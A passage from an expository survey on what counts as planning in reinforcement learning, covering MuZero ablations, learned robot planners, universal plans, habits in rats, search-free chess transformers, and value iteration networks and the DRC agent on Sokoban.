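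Training unrolls the model for five steps along moves the agent really made. At each step, it compares the predicted reward with the observed one, the predicted policy with the search's visit shares, and the predicted value with the return. Training does not require the hidden state to reproduce the screen or the board. Researchers call such a model value equivalent if imagined routes through it earn the same total reward as real ones. If the building had a third room with the same exits as room B but different wallpaper, MuZero could represent that room and room B by one hidden state.

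The learned model departs from the game's rules in other ways. MuZero checks which moves are legal only at the root of the search tree, where it can query the environment. Deeper in the tree it may consider any move, but the network soon learns not to propose moves that never occur in its training games. The search can also continue past the end of a game, and training teaches the network to keep predicting the same value there.

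MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. On 57 Atari video games, it beat R2D2, the best earlier model-free agent, in 42. Searching during play helped much more in Go than in Atari. In Go, MuZero kept improving as its search time increased to ten seconds a move, although it had trained on searches of about a tenth of a second. In Atari, extra simulations brought small gains that levelled off at around 100. MuZero also played Atari well with a single simulation, which amounts to taking the policy network's move without looking ahead. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that by the end of training the raw policy had learned to "internalise the benefits of search".

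"Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model" also tested whether search mattered to training, using Ms. Pacman. The same network learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score when model-free Q-learning replaced MuZero's objective and the search was removed. MuZero still learned an effective policy when the search was cut to six simulations a move, fewer than the game's eight possible actions.

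### Where the search helped

In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) separated these contributions by removing search from one part of MuZero at a time. They used eight tasks: three simulated control tasks (Acrobot, Cheetah and Humanoid), the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero, a toy version of Ms. Pacman called Minipacman, Sokoban, and 9x9 Go. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the full MuZero gets 100, and the figures are medians across the tasks.

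| Variant | Search for training targets | Search to act in training | Search to act at test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-Step | one step only | no | no | 46.7 |
| Learn | full | no | no | 68.5 |
| Data | one step only | yes | no | 66.7 |
| Learn+Data | full | yes | no | 90.3 |
| Full MuZero | full | yes | yes | 100 |

About four-fifths of the gain over the One-Step variant came from search during training. This search provided better targets and better experience, which helped about equally, and using both helped more than using either alone. Search at test time gave a small boost in most tasks and a large one only in Acrobot and Go. The trained network did nearly as well without test-time search even in Sokoban, a game that seems to human players to require planning.

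These results are awkward for the narrower definition. In the Learn variant, the agent runs a full tree search to make its training targets, then acts on its raw policy. If planning means choosing the present action by look-ahead, this search doesn't count as planning, even though a search of the same form counts when the full MuZero uses it to pick moves. A researcher who wants to know what look-ahead did for the agent has to count both uses.

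Hamrick and colleagues then limited the depth of the search during training. Limits of one, two, three or five steps made little difference in most tasks, and two steps recovered reasonable performance even in Sokoban and Go. A two-step search can work because the value function estimates the return beyond the second step. Deep trees helped overall in Ms. Pacman, Acrobot, Sokoban and Go, but hurt in Minipacman.

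More search at test time didn't reliably help either. When the trained agents ran up to 625 simulations per move, their median score fell 4.7 points below the baseline, possibly because errors in the learned model compounded over longer imagined trajectories. Replacing the learned model with the real simulator raised the median by only about 2 points.

Replacing the tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every action in order and ignores the network's priors, worked very badly even with the real simulator. Sokoban has five actions, so five steps of this search try each action once and pick the one with the highest value. This did substantially worse than the raw policy. Hamrick and colleagues attribute the failure to the value function, which had learned from the moves the agent usually makes and was less reliable about the moves it avoids. Monte Carlo tree search is less exposed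 to these errors because the priors keep it away from unusual moves.

Researchers often defend planning because it lets an agent cope with unfamiliar situations. Hamrick and colleagues tested this by training Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and then giving them new ones. Search with the learned model improved scores very slightly up to 125 simulations and reduced them sharply after that. Search with the real simulator helped more, especially for agents that had seen few mazes, but their scores levelled off well below what direct training on the new mazes would have achieved. Search could not make up for a policy and value function that failed to generalise, and if they did generalise, it was unclear why the agent needed a model.

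The evidence comes from one algorithm, MuZero, tested mostly on deterministic, fully observable tasks, and Hamrick and colleagues suspect that popular test environments do not require much sophisticated reasoning. Go is the main exception in their results, and MuZero also gained most from longer searches there. So the claim that look-ahead at the moment of choice improves play holds in some domains and is weak in others.

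### Learned planners

The Minipacman puzzle concerns whether an agent needs a model at all. Robotics researchers have recently asked the related question of how much an agent must search once it has one. Many robot controllers search by the cross-entropy method (CEM). The controller draws 300 random action sequences, runs each through a learned world model, keeps the 30 with the best predicted results, draws 300 new sequences resembling those, and repeats. Thirty rounds require 9,000 rollouts, or simulated runs through the model, for a single decision.

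Even with a perfect model, a planner can sample too few action sequences to find a good one. In *IMWM*, Gao, Han and colleagues (2026) replaced the learned model with the true dynamics and kept the rest of the CEM planner. On a task where a robot arm moves a cube, the planner still failed 139 times, and in 127 of those failures none of the sequences it sampled at either recorded planning point would have reached the goal. Starting the search from a similar human or scripted demonstration and adding a learned score for promising actions raised success from 66.2% to 94.7%. AlphaZero's prior likewise guides its search toward promising actions.

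Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, went further and trained a network to do the planning. Their system, RP1, starts with a plan in which every action is zero and runs it through the world model. A critic, a network that estimates the remaining distance to the goal, scores the predicted end state. RP1 also computes how small changes to each action would alter that score. The planning network uses the plan, its score and these effects to produce a revised plan. RP1 outputs the eighth revision. The whole process uses nine rollouts, including the first evaluation, compared with 9,000 for CEM, the strongest competing method.

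On the cube task with goals 25 steps away, a robot that does nothing succeeds 56% of the time. When scores are rescaled so that doing nothing gets 0, RP1 scored 83.4 and CEM scored 54.5 with the same kind of critic and the same world model. RP1 was 13 times as fast as CEM for one robot and 67 times as fast for 50 planners sharing a processor. RP1 uses a thousandth as many rollouts, but the speedup is smaller because a graphics processor can run many of CEM's rollouts in parallel.

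RP1 also learned to exploit mistakes in the world model. Sommer and Schilling found that one world model predicted that a gripper which had missed the cube would pick it up anyway, and RP1 produced plans that relied on this error. They collected the failures, retrained the model on them and then retrained RP1, which raised success from 92.7% to 95.0%. RP1 also needs new training for every world model and planning distance.

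### One rollout without comparison

RP1 acts on predicted consequences, although it doesn't compare several plans at once as a tree search does. The score of each version of its plan affects the next, and the sensitivities give the network information about whether nearby plans would do better. It is harder to say whether a system plans if it makes one prediction and never scores it.

In *Beyond Action Prediction*, Du, Du and colleagues (2026) call their method "search-free planning". The system, HIJP, pairs a predictor with an inverse model, a network that takes the current state and the goal and returns an action. The inverse model chooses an action, the predictor computes the state that would follow, and the inverse model chooses the next action from that state. After five rounds, the agent carries out the five actions, observes the environment again and makes a new plan.

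HIJP succeeded in 86.8% of trials across four tasks and four levels of difficulty, compared with 81.9% for the best alternative, and it planned 1.9 to 16.5 times as fast as a CEM planner. When Du and colleagues kept HIJP's trained networks but replaced its single rollout with a CEM search, success fell from 82.5% to 69.3% on the three tasks they tested.

A search depends on the score it maximises, so that result doesn't show that comparison is useless. Sommer and Schilling prove that two world models can predict equally well but differ in which of two goals is closer, if closeness means distance between internal states. In one of their navigation tests, CEM succeeded 13.3% of the time using that distance and 73.0% using a learned critic, with the same model and number of rollouts.

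Whether HIJP plans depends on how it uses its predictions, and it never chooses an action because of what would follow. The inverse model picks the first action from the current state and the goal, before the predictor has run. The predictions affect only the second to fifth actions, by supplying the state in which each will begin. If the agent observed the state after every step, it could discard the predictor during play without changing its behavior, and would then be an ordinary policy with a goal among its inputs.

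Suppose someone locks the right door in the hall, and the agent's predictor is updated to reflect this but its inverse model is not. HIJP would choose right, predict that it will still be in the hall, and choose its next action from there. It has no step where the bad prediction could change its first choice. RP1's rollout would give the same plan a poor score, and its planning network would have eight chances to revise it. By Sommer and Schilling's criterion, a planner checks each decision against the world model before acting. HIJP's single rollout does not meet this criterion, although its five actions are a plan in the everyday sense of a list of things to do next.

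## A stored policy or value function as the plan itself

Under the textbook's definition, a frozen policy is the product of planning. On a stronger view, a policy that covers every state is already a plan. In the building example, such a policy includes an ordinary plan ("go right, then take the exit with a reward of 10") and also gives actions for the cases where that plan fails.

On this view, a value function summarizes a plan. The right door's value of 9 condenses a course of action (go through, take the better exit, collect 10 a step later) into one number, and an agent can recover the policy from such numbers.

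### Universal plans

The idea has a history in robotics. Classical planning programs took one initial state and one final state and found a sequence of actions between them. In *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, Schoppers (1987) described a planner that took only a goal. Because what would happen to the robot was unpredictable, the planner worked out a reaction for every foreseeable situation, and events then determined which reactions the robot used. Schoppers called the result a universal plan and argued that it compactly represents every classical plan. In the building example, one universal plan would represent three classical plans, one from each starting place.

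Ginsberg (1989), in *Universal Planning*, defined a universal plan as any function from situations to actions, which is what reinforcement learning calls a policy. He argued that for most problems of interesting size, such a plan would be too large to store. A robot with n independent yes-or-no sensors can face 2ⁿ possible situations, and the plan must cover them all. Ginsberg used a counting argument to work out how large an electronic circuit would have to be to hold such a plan.

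Take 10 sensors and the simplest possible decision, whether to act or not. There are 1,024 situations with two options in each, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ different universal plans. A circuit consists of gates with two inputs and one output, and there are 16 types of gate. To describe a circuit of g gates, one picks a type for each gate, and then picks a source for each of the 2g gate inputs and for the final output. Each source is one of the g gates or one of the 10 sensors. That allows at most

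16ᵍ · (g + 10)²ᵍ⁺¹

circuits. With 62 gates this comes to about 2¹⁰¹⁹, which is less than 4% of the number of plans, so more than 96% of universal plans need at least 63 gates. The same calculation gives about 31,000 gates for 20 sensors and about 20 million for 30. Ginsberg put the requirement at roughly 2ⁿ gates. The exact count is somewhat lower, but the number still nearly doubles with every added sensor.

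Ginsberg also made this point with examples. Someone who spots a winning combination in chess can attack the queen, assume that the opponent will save it, and think again if the opponent does something unexpected. A universal plan needs a reply to every unexpected move in advance. Another example was Schoppers's own, a robot stacking blocks near a baby who keeps moving them. A person in the robot's position would soon try something new, such as carrying both blocks at once or locking the baby in the bathroom, and the choice might depend on whose baby it was. Ginsberg accepted preparing for all the reasonably likely contingencies but objected to preparing for everything, because he thought that an agent must be able to think at the moment of action.

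### Replies to the count

The count applies to arbitrary functions, and few useful functions are arbitrary. Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, pointed out that the same reasoning would prove vision impossible, since a picture with many pixels has exponentially many possible values. Ginsberg had offered the puzzle of stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake" as a hard case, with more than 9! (362,880) possible arrangements. In one day, Chapman wrote a program called Blockhead that solved a 45-block version, with about 10⁵⁶ arrangements, using a central circuit of 152 gates.

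Blockhead does this by marking only a few places in the scene, such as the block it needs next and the top of the pile covering that block. If those two markers are in different places, something is in the way, and Blockhead puts the top block on the table without checking what it is. This answers the puzzle but does not quite vindicate universal plans, because the markers are a form of memory, which Ginsberg's definition excludes, and much of the computation happens in a visual system outside the 152 gates.

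Schoppers's first reply, *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (1989), treated the dispute as a trade-off between time and space. Storing reactions for whole classes of situations uses memory but saves time when the robot has to respond. He considered both extremes undesirable, and defended using more memory than Ginsberg would. He supported this position with numbers in *Estimating Reaction Plan Size* (1994). Ginsberg's estimate assumes that the sensors are independent, but in the blocks world they are not. N blocks have about Nᴺ states, but Schoppers's plans for them grow only as N³. For nine blocks, Nᴺ is about 387 million and N³ is 729, although these are rates of growth and not exact sizes. The plans are smaller because they use variables, so one rule about whatever block is in the way replaces separate rules for each block.

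Some problems have a compact universal plan, but *Towards Efficient Universal Planning* (Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström, 2000) proved that, for planning problems in general, a universal plan that always reaches the goal when it is reachable cannot be both small and fast. Here, "small" and "fast" mean that the plan's size and running time grow only polynomially with the problem. The proof assumes, as most complexity theorists do, that the "polynomial hierarchy", a series of increasingly hard classes of problems, does not collapse to one of its lower levels. It encodes logic puzzles as planning problems, so that a small, fast universal plan would solve puzzles that theorists believe have no small, fast solution.

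A universal plan is easy to build if it doesn't have to be both fast and small. A gigantic table of actions is fast. A small program can instead work out a shortest route to the goal at every step, return the first action and discard the rest. Both count as universal plans, because the definition covers only which action goes with which situation. "The policy is a plan" is therefore true both of a program that plans afresh at each step and of a table that only stores answers.

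The planning program must use shortest routes, because a policy can have an action for every state, each the start of a good plan, and still never reach the goal. This will matter later for chess. Suppose an agent's goal is to open a door, and it can also switch a lamp on or off. When the lamp is on, its planner returns a plan to switch it off and then open the door. When the lamp is off, the planner returns a plan to switch it on and then open the door. Either plan would work if carried out, but a policy built from the first step of each will switch the lamp on and off forever. Jonsson and colleagues give an abstract example with this structure.

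### Cached values and habits

Psychology and neuroscience supply a different objection to calling stored values a plan. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Actions, Policies, Values, and the Basal Ganglia*, describe stored values as a cache of the results that a search would have produced. In one version of actor-critic learning, the agent retrieves exactly the quantities that a tree search would compute on the spot. But they point out that a cached value records how good an action was without recording why.

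The main evidence comes from rats. In a typical experiment, a hungry rat learns to press a lever, which releases a food pellet, and then to enter a compartment called the food magazine to collect it. The experimenters then make the pellets less appealing, either by feeding the rat pellets until it is full or by pairing them with illness. Finally, they let the rat press the lever again without delivering food, so that it cannot learn anything new from the outcome. Moderately trained rats press less than rats that still want the pellets, but extensively trained rats keep pressing even though they no longer want the food.

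Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, explain the difference by two ways of valuing the lever. Tree search follows the consequences of pressing, which releases a pellet that the rat can get by entering the magazine, and finds that the pellet is now worth nothing. The cache holds only a number for pressing, say 1. That number has no link to pellets, so it stays at 1 until the rat has pressed and experienced the worse outcome, just as the Q-learning agent kept going right even though the exit in room B had dropped to 0. Psychologists call this kind of behaviour habitual, and behaviour that changes with the worth of its outcome goal-directed. Both kinds can occur within one sequence. In some experiments, animals carried out the first action but omitted the second, which would have brought them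 the reward they didn't want.

Daw and colleagues propose that the brain keeps both systems because each is more accurate in different circumstances, and that it uses whichever is less uncertain about the value of the action in question. Tree search makes better use of scarce experience, because one new fact about the task immediately affects the value of every action that leads to it. But each step of the search adds error, since a brain can't follow every branch. A cache learns slowly, as Q-learning did in the building, but retrieving a learned value adds no such error.

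Their simulations reproduce the pattern of the experiments:

- Early in training, tree search is the more certain of the two, and behaviour is goal-directed.
- After long training, the cache takes over the lever press, which is two steps from the food.
- Entering the magazine is only one step from the food, so the search has less room for error and keeps control even after long training.
- When the animal has two actions that earn two different foods, its experience is spread more thinly, and tree search again keeps control.

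Lesion studies fit the idea of two separate systems. Rats that lack dopamine input to one part of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, learn the task fairly normally but do not form the habit no matter how long they train. Damage to parts of the prefrontal cortex has the opposite effect and makes even moderately trained rats insensitive to the loss of the reward.

The evidence for the rule that chooses between the systems is weaker. Daw and colleagues aimed to match the qualitative pattern of the data, not exact response rates, and the magazine result they cite was significant only when the experimenters pooled several groups of animals. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* builds on their model but accounts for the time a search takes. The review *Goals and Habits in the Brain* lists uncertainty as one of several suggestions and says the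 question needs much more work. It also describes an alternative in which the model-based system trains the model-free one by feeding it examples, much as Dyna does, so that a habit would partly be a product of planning.

A stored policy can be a plan even though it leaves out the reasons for its actions. Written directions to a friend's house are a plan, and they don't usually explain why to turn left at the church. They do lack the information needed to revise them when the road is closed. The objection to calling a single cached value a plan is stronger, because the value stored for the lever doesn't even include the next step. The rat has to find that step in another entry once it hears the pellet drop.

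### Chess without search

Guez and colleagues consider a hypothetical network that has learned from examples to copy a planner almost perfectly, making it much more sophisticated than the rats' habits or the tables for the building. They argue that definitions requiring explicit look-ahead emphasize the mechanism and neglect its effect, foresight. A copy of a good planner would have foresight, perhaps without explicit look-ahead.

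Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, built something close to this for chess. They extracted about 530 million positions from 10 million Lichess games and had the engine Stockfish 16 search for 50 milliseconds on every legal move in each position. The searches produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning after a given move, and would have taken a single machine about 24 years. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, to predict the estimate from the position and the move. Their largest version has 270 million adjustable parameters. It plays by scoring every legal move and picking the one with the highest score, like an agent that holds Q.

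A smaller network solved 83.3% of chess puzzles when trained to predict Stockfish's value for each move, and 65.7% when trained to predict only Stockfish's preferred move. The gap seems to come mostly from the amount of data, since the move values supply nearly thirty examples for every position.

In fast games against people on Lichess, the large network reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. The ratings are on the Elo scale, where the difference between two players predicts how the points will be shared. Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament against engines, with this outcome for some of the players:

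| Player | Searches during play | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 270 million parameters | no | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, value network only | no | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, value network only | no | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela Chess Zero, 400 simulations | yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per legal move (the teacher) | yes | 2711 | 99.8% |
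| Stockfish 16, 1.5 s per position | yes | 2935 | 100% |

The copy's Elo rating is 412 points below its teacher's. By the usual Elo formula, it would score about 9% of the points in a match between them, so it is not yet the near-perfect copy that Guez and colleagues imagined. Adding search raised Leela's rating by 440 points and AlphaZero's by 478, with the networks unchanged. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that perfect copying is still out of reach and that more scale alone may not be enough.

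The rating of 2895 can't go into the table, because it comes from games against people, a different pool of opponents. The same network's rating against other programs on Lichess was 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the ratings differ because people resign lost games while programs play on, because programs punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely, and because the two pools may not be comparable.

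Playing on hurts the network because it sometimes fails to finish a won game. Stockfish reports a forced win as mate in a given number of moves, but Ruoss and colleagues converted all such reports to a 100% chance of winning, so a mate in three and a mate in five had the same value in training. In one game, a smaller version of the network chose the slower mate. Since it has no memory of its earlier moves, it might abandon that line on the next turn and start another. A discount factor below 1 would have given the quicker mate a higher value. Ruoss and colleagues instead had Stockfish, which searches, choose the move whenever it confirmed that the five best moves were all winning.

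Later networks are stronger. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that the Leela project's designs in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) outperform theirs at a similar size with less computation. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studied one of Leela's networks, BT4, which plays at grandmaster level without search. BT4 won all five of its games against a human rated above 2100, which is well below grandmaster level. The top engines still use search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, on a computer-chess scale that is not comparable to Lichess ratings.

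These results count against part of Ginsberg's argument. He saw no reason to think that a universal plan for chess would fit into a reasonable number of gates, because neighbouring positions can need very different moves, and he thought approximate universal plans suited only activities such as walking. An approximate universal plan for chess now fits into 270 million parameters and competes well with grandmasters. His case for thinking at the moment of action is stronger, since the same networks play much better when combined with search.

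### Three claims about a stored policy

People who call a stored policy a plan may mean that planning produced the policy, that the policy encodes a plan, or that consulting the policy is itself planning. These claims are independent enough that the examples so far differ in which ones hold.

| Policy | Did planning produce it? | Does it encode a plan? | Does it plan when consulted? |
|---|---|---|---|
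| Value-iteration table for the building | yes | yes | no |
| The same table, learned by trial and error | no | yes | no |
| A rat's habit of pressing the lever | perhaps in part | barely | no |
| Ruoss and colleagues' transformer | yes, through Stockfish | approximately | unknown |
| AlphaZero with its search | yes | approximately | yes |

Inspecting a policy can't show whether planning produced it, since two agents can arrive at identical tables, one with planning and one without. Even Schoppers did not think that a universal plan had to come from a planner. In his thesis, *Representation and automatic synthesis of reaction plans* (1989), the robot can usually find something to do before any planning, by searching through rules that describe its actions. He called this an "unplanned plan", and treated the planner's later additions as advice that keeps the robot out of trouble. Ginsberg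 made a similar distinction in *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (1989), between reactive plans meant to cover every situation and caches that mainly store the results of earlier planning.

Ginsberg's count and the theorem of Jonsson and colleagues limit how complete a plan a policy of feasible size can encode, but such a policy can still encode much of one, as the chess network evidently does. The rat experiments show that a cached value omits the outcomes needed to revise it. The lamp and the wandering checkmates show that having an action for every state is not enough for a policy to encode a plan, because the actions must also together lead to the goal.

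None of this shows that a policy plans when it is consulted. A robot that looks up its actions in a table does not plan, but not every trained network is such a table. Chess has far more positions than the transformer could store in its 270 million parameters, and Ginsberg used the same argument about size against universal plans. The transformer also solved 95.4% of the puzzles, though only 1.33% of their starting positions appeared in its training data, so it must be computing its answers.

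The network might compute its answer without looking ahead, by recognising features of a position that usually lead to a win, or it might work through possible replies. Ruoss and colleagues remark that a transformer could carry out successive steps of a search in successive layers. In their tests with the number of parameters held roughly constant, a network with 16 layers solved 81.3% of puzzles and one with two layers solved 54.7%, while 32 layers brought no further gain. This would be expected if the layers were searching, but extra layers also help networks recognise more complicated patterns, so the result doesn't show which of the two the network does.

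If a network chose Stockfish's move in every position, it would be a product of planning and would encode whatever plan Stockfish's choices amount to, but this would not settle whether the network itself plans. It might choose its moves by looking ahead or by recognition alone. Guez and colleagues would accept it as a planner in either case. Someone who disagrees can point out that if a programmer edited the rules in Stockfish, Stockfish would search under the new ones at once, while the network would go on playing the old game until someone retrained it.

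The claim that the Sokoban agents plan has to rest on what their networks encode and what they compute during play because, unlike the chess transformer, the agents were not trained on data from a planner.

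## Planning as an ability that model-free training can produce

Rewards can train any network whose output changes smoothly with its weights, including one whose layers carry out the steps of a planning algorithm. Before Guez and colleagues published their Sokoban agent, several groups built networks with a fixed planning procedure that learned the rest from training, such as which parts of a picture were obstacles. Guez and colleagues left out the planner, and their network learned its own way of solving the puzzles.

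### Value iteration inside a network

In *Value Iteration Networks* (2016), Tamar, Wu and colleagues wanted a policy that could navigate maps it had never been trained on. Each map was a grid with a goal and randomly placed obstacles, and the network received the whole map as an image. Ordinary image networks learned the right moves for the maps they trained on but often failed on new ones.

The design relies on a similarity between a sweep of value iteration and a layer of a convolutional neural network (CNN), a type of network often used for images. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image. At each square, it outputs a weighted sum of the numbers in and around that square. For each state and action, a sweep of value iteration also computes a weighted sum, in which each possible next state's value is weighted by its probability. If the states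 are squares on a map and the agent can only move to a neighbouring square, a 3×3 filter covers every possible next state.

A value iteration network, or VIN, uses this likeness in five steps:

1. A small CNN turns the picture into a reward map, R, with one number for each square.
2. For each action, one filter runs over R and another over the current value map, V, which starts at zero. The sum of the two results is Q for that action in every square.
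3. In every square, the network keeps the largest of the Q-values. These maxima form the new V.
4. The network repeats steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times, K, with the same filters each time.
5. It reads off the Q-values for the square where the agent is standing, and a last layer turns them into a probability for each action.

In symbols, steps 2 and 3 are

Q(s, a) = Σ [u(a, n) R(n) + w(a, n) V(n)], then V(s) = max over a of Q(s, a),

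where the sum runs over the square s and its neighbours n, and u and w are the weights of the two filters for action a. The weights w stand where value iteration has the discounted transition probabilities.

Value spreads by one square per repetition. Suppose the reward map is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, and the filters have learned a discount factor of 0.9. The first repetition gives only the goal a positive value. The second gives 0.9 to the squares next to it, and the third gives 0.81 to the squares two moves away. K must be large enough for value to reach the agent, so when Tamar and colleagues trained with rewards, they used 10 repetitions on 8×8 maps and 20 on 16×16 maps.

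The network learns the reward map and the filters during training. Every step is an ordinary network operation, so training can work backwards from the final choice of action and adjust all the weights together. After training, the reward map was strongly negative at obstacles, strongly positive at the goal and slightly negative everywhere else. The same filters apply in every square, so they can't represent a move that works in open ground but fails beside a wall, and the network had to handle obstacles through rewards instead. *Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable planners* (2021) found this limitation harmful. In its experiments, a VIN often got trapped at a local optimum of its own value function and stopped moving.

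Tamar and colleagues compared the VIN with two networks that had no planning structure. All three learned by imitating optimal routes, and all three then faced new maps:

| Map size | VIN: reached the goal | CNN | Fully convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8×8 | 99.6% | 97.9% | 97.3% |
| 16×16 | 99.3% | 87.6% | 88.3% |
| 28×28 | 97% | 74.2% | 76.6% |

On 28×28 maps, the fully convolutional network chose the wrong move slightly less often than the VIN (9% against 11% of the time), yet it reached the goal far less often. Tamar and colleagues' explanation is that the VIN makes its errors on the less important parts of a route, whereas the other networks learn the easy parts and fail on the hard ones. When they trained the networks with rewards instead of demonstrations, the VIN solved 82.5% of new 16×16 maps and a CNN solved 33.1%.

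An ordinary network with as many layers as the VIN has repetitions could in principle learn the same computation. To test whether it would, Tamar and colleagues gave each repetition its own filters. On 16×16 maps, the success rate fell from 99.3% to 95.6% with all the training data, and from 98.2% to 91.9% with a fifth of it. Reusing one step many times, as value iteration does, therefore helped more when data was scarce.

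The VIN can be trained model-free in the sense relevant here, since nothing in the training rewards it for predicting the next square correctly. But its ability to plan comes largely from its designers, who built in value iteration and a map-shaped grid for it to run on.

### Rollouts and trees inside a network

*Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes I2A, an agent that borrows from decision-time planning. It has an explicit model trained to predict the next image and reward, and it runs a short rollout through the model for each possible action. A second network summarizes the rollouts for the policy, which also receives the real image. I2A is therefore model-based, but its policy learns through training how to use the predictions.

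I2A solved 85% of Sokoban levels with rollouts of five steps and over 90% with rollouts of fifteen. It did far worse when the experimenters swapped its model for one that returned the current picture unchanged, so the predictions mattered. But an I2A with a visibly faulty model, whose pictures lost or duplicated boxes after a few steps, performed as well as one with an accurate model. The performance of a simpler planner that added up predicted rewards collapsed when it used the same faulty model. I2A needed about 1,400 simulated steps per level to solve 87% of levels, while a Monte Carlo tree search with a nearly perfect model needed about 25,000.

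*TreeQN and ATreeC* (Farquhar, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2017) describes a network shaped like a search tree. The network applies a learned transition function to every sequence of actions up to a fixed depth, estimates the value of each state it reaches and backs those values up to the root. The states are lists of numbers inside the network, and training doesn't require them to match anything real, so Farquhar and colleagues say their method can count as model-free. Adding a training objective that pushed the predicted states towards the real ones did not improve performance.

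### Judging planning by its effects

Guez and colleagues doubted that a network needs any of this structure. Judging an agent by its behaviour, as they chose to do, requires some account of how planners behave, and they proposed three signs:

- A planner should cope with new situations drawn from an enormous range, because it can work out its answers from the current position.
- A planner should learn from relatively little data. The usual argument for model-based methods is that the rules of a game like chess are easier to learn than the value of every position.
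- A planner should do better with more time to think, above all where a mistake can't be undone.

None of these signs mentions a model or anything else inside the network.

### The puzzle and the network

Sokoban suits all three tests. In the version Guez and colleagues used, a level is a 10×10 grid with walls around the edge, four boxes and four targets. A program generates the levels, so an agent can't rely on memorised solutions. The agent gets a reward of 1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, 10 for finishing the level and −0.01 for every step. A level ends after at most 120 steps. Guez and colleagues set aside 900,000 levels for training and 100,000 for testing. They also made harder sets by keeping only the levels that partly trained agents had failed in ten attempts. The "medium" set came from a small network's failures and the "hard" set from a larger network's.

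Their network is the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. An LSTM is a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next and uses learned gates to control what it keeps, adds and outputs. A ConvLSTM arranges that state as a grid. In the DRC, each square of the grid has 32 channels, or numbers, in the layer's output and another 32 in its longer-lasting memory. The layer updates every square with 3×3 filters, so each square's update depends on that square and its neighbours.

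The DRC stacks three such layers. One pass through the stack is a tick, and the network runs three ticks for each step in the game, with the same weights every time. If s is the network's internal state, i is its encoding of the current picture and f is one tick, then

sₜ = f(f(f(sₜ₋₁, iₜ), iₜ), iₜ).

The third layer's output feeds back into the first layer at the next tick, and the state carries over when the agent moves, so each step adds nine layers of computation to the results of earlier steps. A shortcut sends a summary of the whole board to every square, because filters alone would spread information by only one square per layer. After the third tick, ordinary layers turn the state into a policy and a value. Researchers call this network DRC(3,3), for its three layers and three ticks, and the smallest version DRC(1,1).

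Like the VIN, the DRC uses small filters on a grid and repeats the same computation. But it has no reward map, no channels reserved for actions and no step that takes a maximum, and its designers did not assign a meaning to any of its channels.

Guez and colleagues trained it with an actor-critic method. After each action a, training changes the policy's weights in proportion to

(g − v) ∇ log π(a),

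where v is the return that the critic predicted and g is an estimate of the return the agent got, made up of the rewards from a short stretch of play and the critic's estimate of the rest. The last part is the direction in which a change of weights makes the action more likely. With a discount factor of 0.97, the 10 points for finishing a level in 30 steps are worth about 4 at the start, so a fatal push in the first few moves has a noticeable effect on the return. Nothing in this rule asks the network to predict the next board.

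### Levels solved

Guez and colleagues trained several networks in the same framework and tested them on new levels. In the table, ResNet is a deep CNN in which each block adds its output to its input. The flat LSTM has a memory like the DRC's but without the grid layout. ATreeC is the version of Farquhar and colleagues' tree that outputs a policy.

| Network | Planning structure | Solved after 20 million steps | Solved after 1 billion steps |
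|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | none | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet | none | 14% | 96% |
| CNN | none | 25% | 92% |
| I2A, 15-step rollouts | learned model and rollouts | 21% | 84% |
| Flat LSTM | none | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC | tree | 1% | 57% |
| VIN | value iteration | 12% | 56% |

The networks with built-in planners scored lower than the plain CNN. I2A also scored below the 90% its designers reported, and Guez and colleagues attribute this gap to differences in set-up. The original I2A used a model trained beforehand and was given a new level in every episode.

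In the 2017 I2A experiments, the standard model-free network stayed below 60%, and a version with twice the channels reached 70%. Both had only three convolutional layers. Guez and colleagues used more layers and a different training algorithm, and their plain CNN reached 92%, which closed the gap between model-free and model-based agents. The poor 2017 scores therefore reflect the limits of those particular networks more than the limits of model-free training.

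The VIN probably failed because its planner doesn't suit Sokoban. A VIN keeps one value per square, which is enough when a state is just the agent's position. A Sokoban state also includes the positions of the boxes. On an open 8×8 floor, a player and four boxes can be arranged in about 38 million ways, too many to represent with a hundred values. On a 32×32 navigation grid, where the planner fits the problem, the VIN solved 80% of levels after a million steps, compared with 30% for the DRC and 3% for a CNN. After ten million steps, the DRC was slightly ahead, at 99% to the VIN's 97%.

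ATreeC's trees are only two or three moves deep, while Sokoban solutions run to dozens of moves. But Hamrick and colleagues found that shallow search was enough for MuZero on Sokoban, so depth alone can't explain the result.

The DRC also has some useful structure built in, since its memory has the same layout as the board. The flat LSTM, which lacks that layout, solved only 74% of levels, and Guez and colleagues acknowledge that the spatial memory contributes significantly to their results. It is fair to say that the DRC has structure suited to puzzles on a grid but none specific to planning.

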